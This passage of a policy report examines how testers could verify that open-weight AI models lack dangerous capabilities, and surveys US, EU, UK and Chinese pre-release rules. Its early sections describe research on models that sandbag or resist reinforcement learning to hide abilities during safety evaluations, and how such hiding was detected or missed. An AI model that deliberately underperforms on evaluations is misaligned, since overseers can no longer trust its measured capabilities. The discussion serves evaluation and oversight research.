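| Oak | Sandbagging only on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
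| Yew | Honest copy of the small comparison model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

Before it could train the models, the blue team was right about only one of the five. It wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", one of the two sandbaggers. With training access, it was right about two. Its probabilities are probably exaggerated, because the rules required high confidence to win, but the errors are still striking. It suspected Yew partly because it expected a model of that apparent size to do better.

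Fine-tuning worked much better than this record suggests. The blue team trained Cedar on a single correct answer from the test and recovered its full performance. The team ran out of time before doing the same for Oak on the hacking puzzles. When the researchers tried this after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. But training also raised some honest models' scores, including Baobab's by 10 points on a science test, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

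That ambiguity matters less for an absence standard than for an audit of honesty. If one training example takes a model over the threshold, the model fails whether it was hiding the ability or learned it quickly, because an attacker could use the same example. The distinction matters when the score rises a lot but stays below the threshold, because if the model was hiding the ability, a better attack might recover more of it.

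The game also exposed a weakness in tests that only remove refusals. Training the two sandbagging models to comply with requests did not improve their scores. Compliance training of the kind Thinking Machines reported for Inkling could therefore miss sandbagging, although nothing suggests that Inkling was sandbagging. Training on unrelated tasks helped with Cedar but would not reliably expose a model that, like Oak, underperforms on only one kind of task. To rule out sandbagging on a dangerous task, testers have to train the model on correct examples of that task.

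Taylor and colleagues studied only one blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice game, so their results do not give a reliable detection rate. They also warn that models that sandbag for reasons of their own may be harder to unlock than models that respond to a password.

### When training for reward fails

A model can resist reinforcement learning by never trying a good answer, which leaves nothing to reward. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to hold back in this way whenever a task carried a sign that it was a safety evaluation.

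Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to biology questions improved an ordinary model's accuracy but lowered the accuracy of a model trained to resist. The resisting model still improved on questions without the sign to resist. On programming tasks, a model strongly trained to resist also kept its scores low throughout.

Training on supervised examples removed the resistance. Ten steps of training on worked biology answers raised accuracy on the marked questions from 80% to 98%, and the programming models recovered within about 100 steps. This matters for the gpt-oss tests because Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning. There is no evidence that gpt-oss resisted it, but a standard should require both supervised training and reinforcement learning. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that full worked examples may not exist for the most worrying capabilities,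 and suggest that testers could try examples from easier tasks or weaker models.

They also found a warning sign that takes fewer resources to check. Adding moderate random noise to part of a resisting model's weights temporarily improved its scores on the marked programming tasks, while the same noise only lowered its scores on unmarked ones. Another model could also identify the resisting models by reading their answers. Both methods may have worked because the models reasoned openly about underperforming, which a more capable model might not do.

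Testers should try their methods on control models that hide abilities in several ways. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a control that is harder to unlock than an ordinary password-locked model. Its developers added circuit breaking, so a missing password changes the model's internal activations as well as its answers. A team that can unlock only the easier kind has less reason to trust a low score.

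### Models trained to fail the test

A developer that knows the test can train against it, either deliberately or by adjusting its methods until the score falls. For example, it could suppress the answers to multiple-choice questions while leaving the model able to explain the same material in a conversation. Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of common tampering tests encourages developers to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. Publishing a common test would make results easier to compare, but it would also let every developer train against that test.

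Held-out tasks are those the developer never used to design its filter, train its model or choose between versions. They show whether the weakness extends beyond the examples the developer worked with. Testers should also change the format by asking for written answers, using other languages or supplying tools in a different way. Even a small change can matter. The red team made Oak's performance depend on the indentation of the list of available tools, and switching from the usual four spaces to two raised Oak's score by 13 points.

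A secret test set gives stronger protection because the developer cannot train on questions it has never seen. In an invented example, a model gets 31% on 200 public questions and 52% on 200 secret ones. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large, so either the secret questions are easier or the developer trained the model to score low on the public ones. Testers can find out which by giving both sets to models whose developers had no reason to suppress the subject.

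Secret test questions become less reliable the more they are used. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, all with a true score of 50%, and publishes the one that scores lowest on the 200 secret questions. That score would be about 43% by chance alone. A standard should therefore limit the number of submissions and require that every result be published and the questions be replaced regularly.

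Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to repeat a test or find its mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues could identify 405 easily guessed WMDP questions because the questions were public. RAND's *Canary*, a joint project with METR, aims to develop transparent methods for testing models before release and to share the results widely. This would be difficult if all the questions stayed secret.

Partial disclosure would make results from secret test questions easier to check. Testers could publish harmless sample questions, give the full set to a second qualified team, and release questions they no longer use. They could also publish a cryptographic hash of the set before testing. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. Anyone who later received the questions could use the hash to confirm that nobody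 had changed them after seeing the results. Some questions about pathogens would still be too dangerous to release, so only a few approved teams could independently replicate the results.

### Matching the tested model to the released one

A hash can also show whether a developer has published the model that the testers attacked. The testers calculate it from their copy of the weights and publish it with their results. Anyone who downloads the model can repeat the calculation in minutes. If the hashes match, the files are the same for all practical purposes.

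The hash should cover everything that affects the model's behaviour, including its settings and the files that convert text into tokens and format the prompt. Oak's dependence on indentation shows that a small formatting change can matter. Compressed versions need their own hashes because compression changes the weights. Testers would have to attack those versions separately, or at least confirm that the developer produced them from the tested file with a stated tool and check that their scores have not risen.

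A matching hash is evidence only that the published weights are the ones that were tested. It does not show how the developer trained the model or whether the attacks were any good. It is also of little use if the testers reached the model only through the developer's servers, since they could not calculate the hash themselves. They could rerun some of their tests on the published weights, but similar scores would not prove that the two models were identical.

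Under this rule, testing a near-final version, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss, is not enough. If the hashes differ, other methods can at least show whether the two models are related. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests for whether developers trained two models independently, and methods that reconstruct a model's ancestry from its weights.

### Evidence that the developer filtered the data

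Checking the training data is useful even if attacks on the actual weights have failed, because a better attack may exist. Proof that the model never saw the relevant material would give an independent reason to expect other attacks to require substantial resources too. Developers' public statements have been too vague to prove this, so auditors need other evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
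|---|---|---|
| Filter log, with each document's hash, score and outcome | What the developer recorded the filter as doing | Whether the log is genuine and complete, and whether training used the filtered data |
| Sample of the training data, drawn by the auditor | An upper limit on how common the unwanted material is | Whether rare documents remain, and whether the developer trained on this data |
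| Rerun of part of the training | That this part used the stated data | What happened in the rest of the run |
| Retraining at small scale | How much the filter reduces the capability in small models | Whether the large model used the filter, and whether the effect is the same at its size |

These kinds of evidence are much stronger together. An auditor can rerun the filter on randomly chosen documents and compare the results with the log. If the developer published a hash of the full data list before training began, it cannot substitute a cleaner list later without detection. The auditor can then take two saved versions of the model from the training run, train the earlier one on the data listed between them, and check whether the result closely matches the later one. The two may differ slightly because large training runs are hard to reproduce exactly. Casper and colleagues call such methods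 "proof of training".

Random samples are poor at finding rare documents. If an auditor reads 3,000 randomly chosen documents and finds no hazardous ones, the 95% upper bound on the hazardous share is 0.1%. In a training set of 400 million documents, that could still be 400,000 hazardous ones. Auditors should also search the whole set for specialist terms, which takes little computing. They should choose the terms themselves so that they don't repeat the developer's omissions. The search will still miss hazardous material that uses different words.

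An auditor can afford to test the filter by retraining at small scale. At the chip prices used earlier, it would cost about $800 to train two models with a billion weights each, one on 20 billion tokens of filtered data and the other on the same amount of unfiltered data. A pair like those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $150,000. If the small filtered model scores as well on questions about the subject as the unfiltered one, the filter does not work. If it scores much worse, the auditor still needs the training records to confirm that the same filter was used on the large model's data.

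Auditors can also measure how well the finished model predicts documents that the filter supposedly removed, then compare this with how well it predicts similar documents written after training ended. If it predicts the removed documents much better, it may have been trained on them. However, it may have been trained on quotations or copies from elsewhere, so auditors should check the records more closely before drawing a conclusion.

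### Access for outside testers

Outside testers need the weights on computers they control. A fine-tuning service run by the developer would let them train the model on correct examples, but not add noise, edit the weights or calculate a hash. The developer might also see their secret questions. Developers of closed models can reasonably object that handing over the weights risks theft. This objection is much weaker for an open release, because the developer plans to publish the weights anyway. However, a leak before the verdict would defeat the purpose of testing.

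Testers also need the developer's advice on training the model, and either a version without refusals or the means to make one. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that OpenAI turned off its biological content filters for the assessment, and that SecureBio also tested a variant it calls "railfree". That variant outperformed every model SecureBio had previously tested on one of its agentic evaluations, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. Such access helps measure what a model can do, but checking a claim of absence would also require the training records. METR reviewed the gpt-oss tests from documents and transcripts, so it could not have made these checks.

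The blue team in the auditing game had 240 person-hours for five models and ran out of time before trying the method that would have exposed Oak. If a developer gives testers a week, its model may pass only because the testers did not finish. The standard should set a minimum testing period, counted from when the testers have working access, and allow more time if the developer changes the model.

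The testers need a larger computing budget than the attacker. If the standard is based on a $100,000 attack, the testers have to run that attack on the candidate, on a control model with a hidden capability and on a reference model. A second team would then attack the candidate again. These four attacks come to $400,000 before staff costs, or more if the testers want to see whether scores keep rising when they spend more than $100,000 on an attack.

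### Protecting dangerous material and trade secrets

A successful attack test produces a dangerous model, so the testers should work on computers with no open connection to the internet, restrict who can copy files, and delete the attacked weights once a second team has confirmed the result. Any browsing tool should use a stored copy of the web or a monitored connection. Examples of dangerous tasks done correctly need similar protection. Where possible, testers can practise on harmless stand-ins first, so that fewer people handle the real material.

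The developer's remaining secrets are mostly its data and training methods. Auditors can inspect these at the developer's offices, run their own searches and take away only the results. The developer can also use hashes here to commit to a list of documents without revealing them. But the auditors must choose the searches and samples, or the developer could show them only the clean parts.

The testers may not want the developer to see their questions, and the developer may not want to hand over its model. In principle, homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to work on data without decrypting it, could keep both private. But Casper and colleagues report that existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, far fewer than a modern language model has. A locked-down computer that both sides have inspected, and that releases only the scores, is more practical,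 though both sides then have to trust the hardware and the people who run it.

Confidentiality agreements should cover specific hazardous details and trade secrets, but not the verdict. Testers need the right to publish the hash of the model, the attack budget they used, the scores that are safe to release, and a list of any access the developer refused. If a refusal prevented a required check, the result should be inconclusive, even if the model scored below the threshold on every test the developer allowed.

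## What existing rules require before release

Governments already test some AI models before release, and a few rules require developers to run tests. How close a rule comes to demanding proof that dangerous capabilities are absent depends on which models it covers, whether it requires tests after someone has deliberately modified the model, whether a failed test blocks release, and who sees the result.

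### The federal order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. It also required them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the defence department, decides which models meet that threshold after consulting other officials.

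The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model, and help choose those partners.

Under the order, the government asks for early access to a model that crosses this threshold, but the developer can still release it. An absence standard would stop the release. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. The words "publication" and "distribution" seem broad enough to include open weights.

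The process covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. The order doesn't mention fine-tuning or the removal of safeguards. The classified process may include both, but outsiders cannot check.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three ways the review could leave gaps: major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. The 30-day limit looks like a serious problem for tests meant to show that dangerous capabilities are absent. Even with a government's resources, testers would probably struggle to finish a full attack test and have a second team repeat it in that time.

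### The unpublished testing framework

A White House official said the government had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). But the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

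OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that attended a White House meeting on 4 August about the government's unpublished AI review framework, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. By September, a coalition from the left and right was calling for the framework to be published.

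Press reports agree that the framework exempts some open models but differ on which ones. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, describe an exemption based partly on cost. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes one for open-weight models made by US companies. An expensive American open-weight model might therefore face review under the first description but not under the second. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a report that the vetting would cover only top-tier products from US developers, which would also exclude every Chinese model. The framework's text would resolve this, but it is not public.

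If the broader exemption is real, the review leaves out the releases that nobody can reverse. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet through a testing vendor's mistake and altered an outside company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should excuse the newer model from the same testing.

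MacCarthy has a weaker answer to the common objection that reviewing an open model's guardrails is pointless because users can remove them. He replies that people can also remove a closed model's safety features, for example by fine-tuning it. But the provider of a closed model can watch for this and cut off access. A better reply is that reviewers can remove the guardrails themselves and then test the model, which is how an absence standard would work.

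The government can publish the threshold and still keep its tests secret. There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. Semafor's columnist argues that the science of testing is immature, that the review's real use is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, and that the government would want to keep those capabilities private anyway. But a developer needs to know at least the threshold to aim for a stated level of absence. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) points out that under export rules on encryption, companies could for decades look up the key lengths that triggered the rules, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

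The NSA's double role is another weakness. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside the agency has the expertise and authority to catch its mistakes. It could wrongly include or exclude a model, and a developer that disagreed with a designation would have no published criterion to cite.

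The framework may also be less voluntary than it looks. De Mooy notes that while the government was developing it, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. Officials can therefore use other powers to stop a closed model, but they do so at their discretion rather than because the model failed a known test.

### Government testing by agreement

CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that helped test Kimi K3, also tests American models before release. It made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and later with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that the new agreements allow testing in classified settings.

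Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Experts from other agencies can join the assessments through the TRAINS Taskforce. Testing these versions covers the removal of refusals, but the announced terms don't include training the model for the dangerous capability. Omitting that training may be sensible for a closed model that customers cannot fine-tune, but it is the most informative part of testing a model whose weights will be open.

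The agreements also don't cover Meta, Reflection AI or Thinking Machines, which publish weights. CAISI can test an open-weight model without an agreement once it has access, as it did with Moonshot's Kimi K3, but its findings gave it no power over that model's release.

Outsiders now learn less from this work than they did in July, when CAISI published the K3 results. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics worry that the centre could alter or tone down its findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more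 money and influence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. That could pay for some attack tests at $100,000 each, but hardly for two independent teams on every major release.

### The draft guidance from NIST

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as AI 800-1, contains the most detailed federal description of an attack test. It is a draft set of voluntary guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency. It covers general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. The guidelines can therefore cover a model because of what an attacker could turn it into, regardless of its safeguards at release.

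Several of its recommendations match parts of an absence standard:

- Testers should get the best performance they can out of the model, including by fine-tuning it. If a real attacker could put in more effort than the testers did, they should allow for the difference when they interpret the score.
- Red teams should consider every level of access an attacker might have, up to the weights themselves, and find the lowest level at which they succeed.
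- Test tasks that stand in for a harmful act should be at least as easy as the act.
- Developers should consider leaving a margin of safety for methods that attackers learn after release, and a larger one where the harm is more severe or less certain.

The draft also suggests offering a model through a hosted service before publishing its weights, because a developer has very few ways to undo the release once the weights are public.

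The guidelines set no common threshold or attack budget, and the developer decides what a bad result means. If safeguards cannot manage the risk adequately, the developer should decide, based on its own risk tolerance, whether to change or delay the release. The guidelines also concern marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, so a developer could follow all of them and still publish a model with a dangerous capability.

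NIST recommends that developers publish their test methods and results in as much detail as is safe. If they complied, outsiders would learn far more than they do under the secret framework. The status of NIST's guidelines has been uncertain since they appeared in January 2025. The orders they were meant to carry out included Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump rescinded that month. The consultation closed in March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* records no final version.

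### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026) and one page long (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It will have an outside auditor or evaluator assess the same thing, and appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed.

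The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the auditor's task as judging whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could answer yes for a model protected only by a filter and monitoring, even though neither would remain in place once the model's weights were published. The quoted text does not require the auditor to check whether the model has a particular capability after someone has tampered with it.

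Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single method of testing. Two companies could hire different auditors, run tests of very different strength, and both report no problems. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards, and they acknowledged that it might make sense to put these steps into law as the technology develops. But the Associated Press reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. Developers can also restrict the access of the evaluators they hire.

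The accord requires companies to fix the problems they identify, so it may delay some releases. After a worrying audit, a board committee could refuse to publish a model's weights, or it could decide that a better filter was enough.

### New York and California

New York nearly adopted a rule that would have blocked some releases. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning roughly the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. Developers' test procedures would also have had to consider whether someone could modify the model in a way that increased the risk. The bill therefore included two parts of an absence standard, a bar on release and testing that considers modification, although "unreasonable risk"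 is much harder to apply than a score.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The agreed version is modelled on California's SB 53 and drops the ban on deployment. It instead requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Developers must therefore explain how they test for catastrophic risk, but the state does not prescribe which attacks to test against or set a passing score. Incident reports are less useful for open-weight models because the developer cannot monitor how they are used.

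Two California bills concern the people who would check such claims. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let private bodies approved by the state certify AI models, and would give developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over harm. Certification would be optional, so a developer could still release a model that failed, but without the legal protection. That protection could be a strong incentive for a company with a lot to lose in court, but a weak one for a small group that publishes weights anonymously or from abroad. AB 1405, from the same year, would have AI auditors register with a state agency and give the public a way to report misconduct. It would make auditors more accountable but would not require anyone to hire one before release.

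### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, binds developers who place general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. Its stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which would cost roughly $33 million at the chip prices used earlier. The European Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations as having systemic risk if their impact is comparable. A specialised biology model such as Evo 2 probably falls outside these rules, since it isn't a general-purpose model.

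The Act's exemption for open-source AI is narrow. It excuses the developer of a freely licensed open-weight model from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but the developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so the most capable open-weight models have the same safety duties as closed ones.

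Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. The article does not specify whether adversarial testing means attacking the model with clever prompts or changing its weights. The two can give very different results, as the unlearning experiments showed, so the Commission's interpretation of the phrase could greatly affect what an evaluation finds.

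The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, provides much of the detail, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security requires signatories to use state-of-the-art methods, including fine-tuning, better tools and more computing power during the test, to bring out a model's capabilities. Signatories must at least match what a realistic attacker could do and guard against sandbagging. In effect, each company has to define an attacker, but the company can set the budget itself.

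Independent outside evaluators must also test the model. The Code allows exceptions if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the company has looked hard for a qualified evaluator and not found one. The second exception could matter in biology, where few groups can run these tests.

The Code has no separate procedure for open-weight release, but some of its provisions apply directly to such releases. Safeguards must withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, given how the developer plans to release the model. A company that intends to publish weights would find it very hard to meet this requirement by training the model to refuse harmful requests. The duty to protect weights from theft ends when the company makes them public.

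A signatory may release a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin. Otherwise it has to take further measures, which can include withholding the model. Of the rules covered here, this is the closest to one that blocks release. But the company defines the unacceptable levels of capability and decides whether its model has reached one. Before release, it normally reports its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but it does not have to wait for approval. The public gets a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

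From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission evaluate models itself, impose fines, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers could correct a bad release of a closed model, but withdrawing an open-weight model would remove only the official copy.

The Act also does little about people who restore a missing capability. Commission guidance from 2025 generally treats someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification took more than a third of the computing used for the original training. Attacks like those described earlier use a tiny fraction of that. The EU's rules could therefore catch the problem mainly through the original developer's test before release.

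### The United Kingdom and China

The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the government, not a regulator. It tests closed models when developers give it access, and open-weight models when it can obtain the weights. It can use any attack, and it published much of the evidence on cyber tests and sandbagging discussed earlier. But no law requires developers to submit models to it, and it cannot block a release. A developer whose model did badly would face embarrassment if the institute published the result, and perhaps pressure from ministers.

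Since August 2023, interim measures in China have required providers of public generative AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. The measures do not apply to organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company that only uploads weights for others to run may therefore be exempt. It would be covered if it also ran a chatbot, as many Chinese developers do.

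The tests mostly concern content. TC260-003, a 2024 technical standard for these assessments, requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse. A model that refuses may still be able to answer, so a pass means little once the weights are public and users can train the model to stop refusing.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee revised in 2025, discusses open-source models and the spread of knowledge about weapons. But it is voluntary guidance and sets no capability threshold for publishing weights. The Z.AI and Concordia AI framework deals with open-weight release more directly, but it is also voluntary.

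### The rules compared

| Rule | Models covered | Tests after adversarial modification | Whether a failed test blocks release | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 and its framework | Models above a secret cyber threshold; some open models reportedly exempt | Not in the order; framework unpublished | No | Government; developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
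| CAISI agreements | Models from five developers | Safeguards often reduced or removed; no announced duty to train for the capability | No | Government and the developer |
| NIST AI 800-1 (draft) | Large general models that are dangerous or easily made so | Recommended, including fine-tuning | No; the developer decides | The developer; public report recommended |
| White House accord | Frontier models from six companies | Not specified | No, but companies agree to fix problems | A committee of the company's board |
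| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier models from large developers | Not specified | No | Public sees safety plans; state receives incident reports |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Models submitted for certification | Left to the certifying body | No; the developer loses legal protection | The certifying body |
| California AB 1405, as introduced | None; it covers auditors | No | No | Not specified |
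| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with systemic risk, open or closed | Adversarial testing, not defined | Not automatically; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | The AI Office, on request |
| EU Code of Practice | The same models, if the developer signs | Yes, matched to a realistic attacker | Yes, if the developer judges the risk unacceptable | The AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
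| UK AI Security Institute | Models it can get access to | Possible, not required | No | The institute and developer; public if the institute publishes |
| China's interim measures | Public AI services in mainland China | No | Yes for many services; publishing weights alone may not be covered | The authorities |

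## Choosing who sets the standard and who certifies

Most existing rules and guidelines leave the important decisions about a model to one organisation. A developer that follows NIST's draft decides how much risk to accept, designs the test, runs it and interprets the result. OpenAI did all of this for gpt-oss, and the outsiders it consulted could only comment on the method. Under an absence standard, a favourable decision would let a developer release a model irreversibly, so who makes that decision matters more.

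### Four jobs

The first job is to set the acceptable risk by choosing the harm, the threshold and the attack budget. Technical evidence can inform but not settle these choices. Whether a model should have to withstand a $100,000 attack or a $5 million one depends on how much danger people will accept in return for open models, and the people in danger should have a say. The other jobs are to write the test method, run the test, and issue or refuse the certificate.

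| Job | Public authority | Technical skill | Secret or hazardous knowledge | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the acceptable risk | Essential | Enough to understand expert advice | Some, about real attackers | From developers |
| Write the test method | Useful | Essential | Essential for the secret tasks | From any one developer |
| Run the test | Not needed | Essential | Essential | From the developer |
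| Issue or refuse the certificate | Essential | Enough to judge the evidence | Access to the full results | From the developer, the testers and politicians |

No organisation is strong in every column, which is one reason to divide the work. Another is that mistakes are harder to catch when one body does several jobs. A body that can adjust the threshold after seeing the scores may be tempted to do so, and testers who wrote the method are less likely than others to notice what it leaves out. Dividing the work takes longer, though, and a check may be missed because each body assumes another has done it. The standard would have to name one body responsible for each condition of a pass.

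### Developers and the 737 MAX

Developers know their models best. They have the chips, training records and engineers, and they can test a model while there is still time to change it. OpenAI used its own reinforcement learning system to attack gpt-oss, and few outside testers could match that system. The obvious objection to letting developers test their own models is that they lose money if a model fails the test.

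Aviation shows how much of its work a regulator can end up handing to the company it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some employees of aircraft manufacturers to approve designs on its behalf, while the manufacturers still pay them. It does this because it could not hire enough engineers to examine every part of every aircraft. The FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to a 2020 report by the US Transportation Department's inspector general.

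During development, Boeing gave flight-control software called MCAS much more power to push the aircraft's nose down. It did not send the FAA a revised safety assessment, and key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. House transportation committee investigators later obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey of employees authorised to do certification work on the FAA's behalf. Of those who responded, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

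In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but tightened it, including by restricting it for new safety-critical features until the FAA had reviewed them itself. That approach seems right for AI too, because delegation works best for familiar designs, where the regulator knows which questions to ask, and new frontier models are rarely familiar. The FAA was also able to ground the 737 MAX for 20 months, whereas a regulator that wrongly trusted a developer's test of an open-weight model could not withdraw the model after release.

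A developer should still attack its own model and give the results to the outside testers, who would otherwise waste weeks rediscovering what its engineers already know. But the testers should treat those results as a starting point and repeat the attacks that the verdict depends on.

### Industry bodies

An industry body can combine the knowledge of several developers and update a test faster than a legislature can. It can also fund research without controlling it, as the Frontier Model Forum did when it helped pay for the laboratory trial with novices.

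An industry body's members would be writing the test they have to pass. They could make it too easy or, if most of them sold closed models, needlessly hard for competitors who publish weights. The body is therefore well suited to suggesting attacks and test tasks but badly suited to choosing the passing threshold.

The companies that signed the White House accord are about to try a version of self-regulation. In December they agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors could therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to check against.

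### Government institutes

A government institute can use classified information about attackers, handle hazardous biology legally and work without payment from developers. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has shown that a government can also recruit skilled people. But a government institute answers to politicians, who may want a national champion to pass or a company they dislike to fail.

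The American centre that tested Kimi K3 is a worrying example. In April 2026 officials hired a director and fired him within days, the Associated Press reports, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been filling in. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. The Associated Press also reports that staff reported informally to the White House, citing only two unnamed former officials, and it gives no example of an altered finding. But outsiders can no longer read the findings, so they would have trouble noticing if someone altered one.

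The centre's access also depends on the developers' goodwill. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI are memoranda of understanding, which the parties had renegotiated by May. A certifier would need a legal right to the weights.

The Federation of American Scientists published a proposal in October that would separate testing from the final decision, which security-cleared agencies would still make. The defence department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess models under the June order. These centres already have secure facilities, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. A second group of experts could then catch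 the NSA's mistakes, but the centres depend on the defence department for most of their work, so the proposal does less to protect them from political pressure.

### The dispute over British access

UK AISI's experience in September 2026 shows how one government can limit another's testing. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had said the model was available only to certain US organisations.

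On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official defended the request by saying that the developers are American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Both companies had released new models two days earlier (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

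The institute kept some access. De Zoete noted that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would be able to test leading models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal of the American position. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the institute was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

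Washington had a defensible reason for going first. If a model can break into government networks, the government will want to repair them before many people can use the model. But the episode means a British certificate for an American model would depend on American permission. If the model's weights were published, UK AISI could download and test it without asking anyone, but refusing a certificate then would be too late to prevent its release.

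### Private auditors and who pays them

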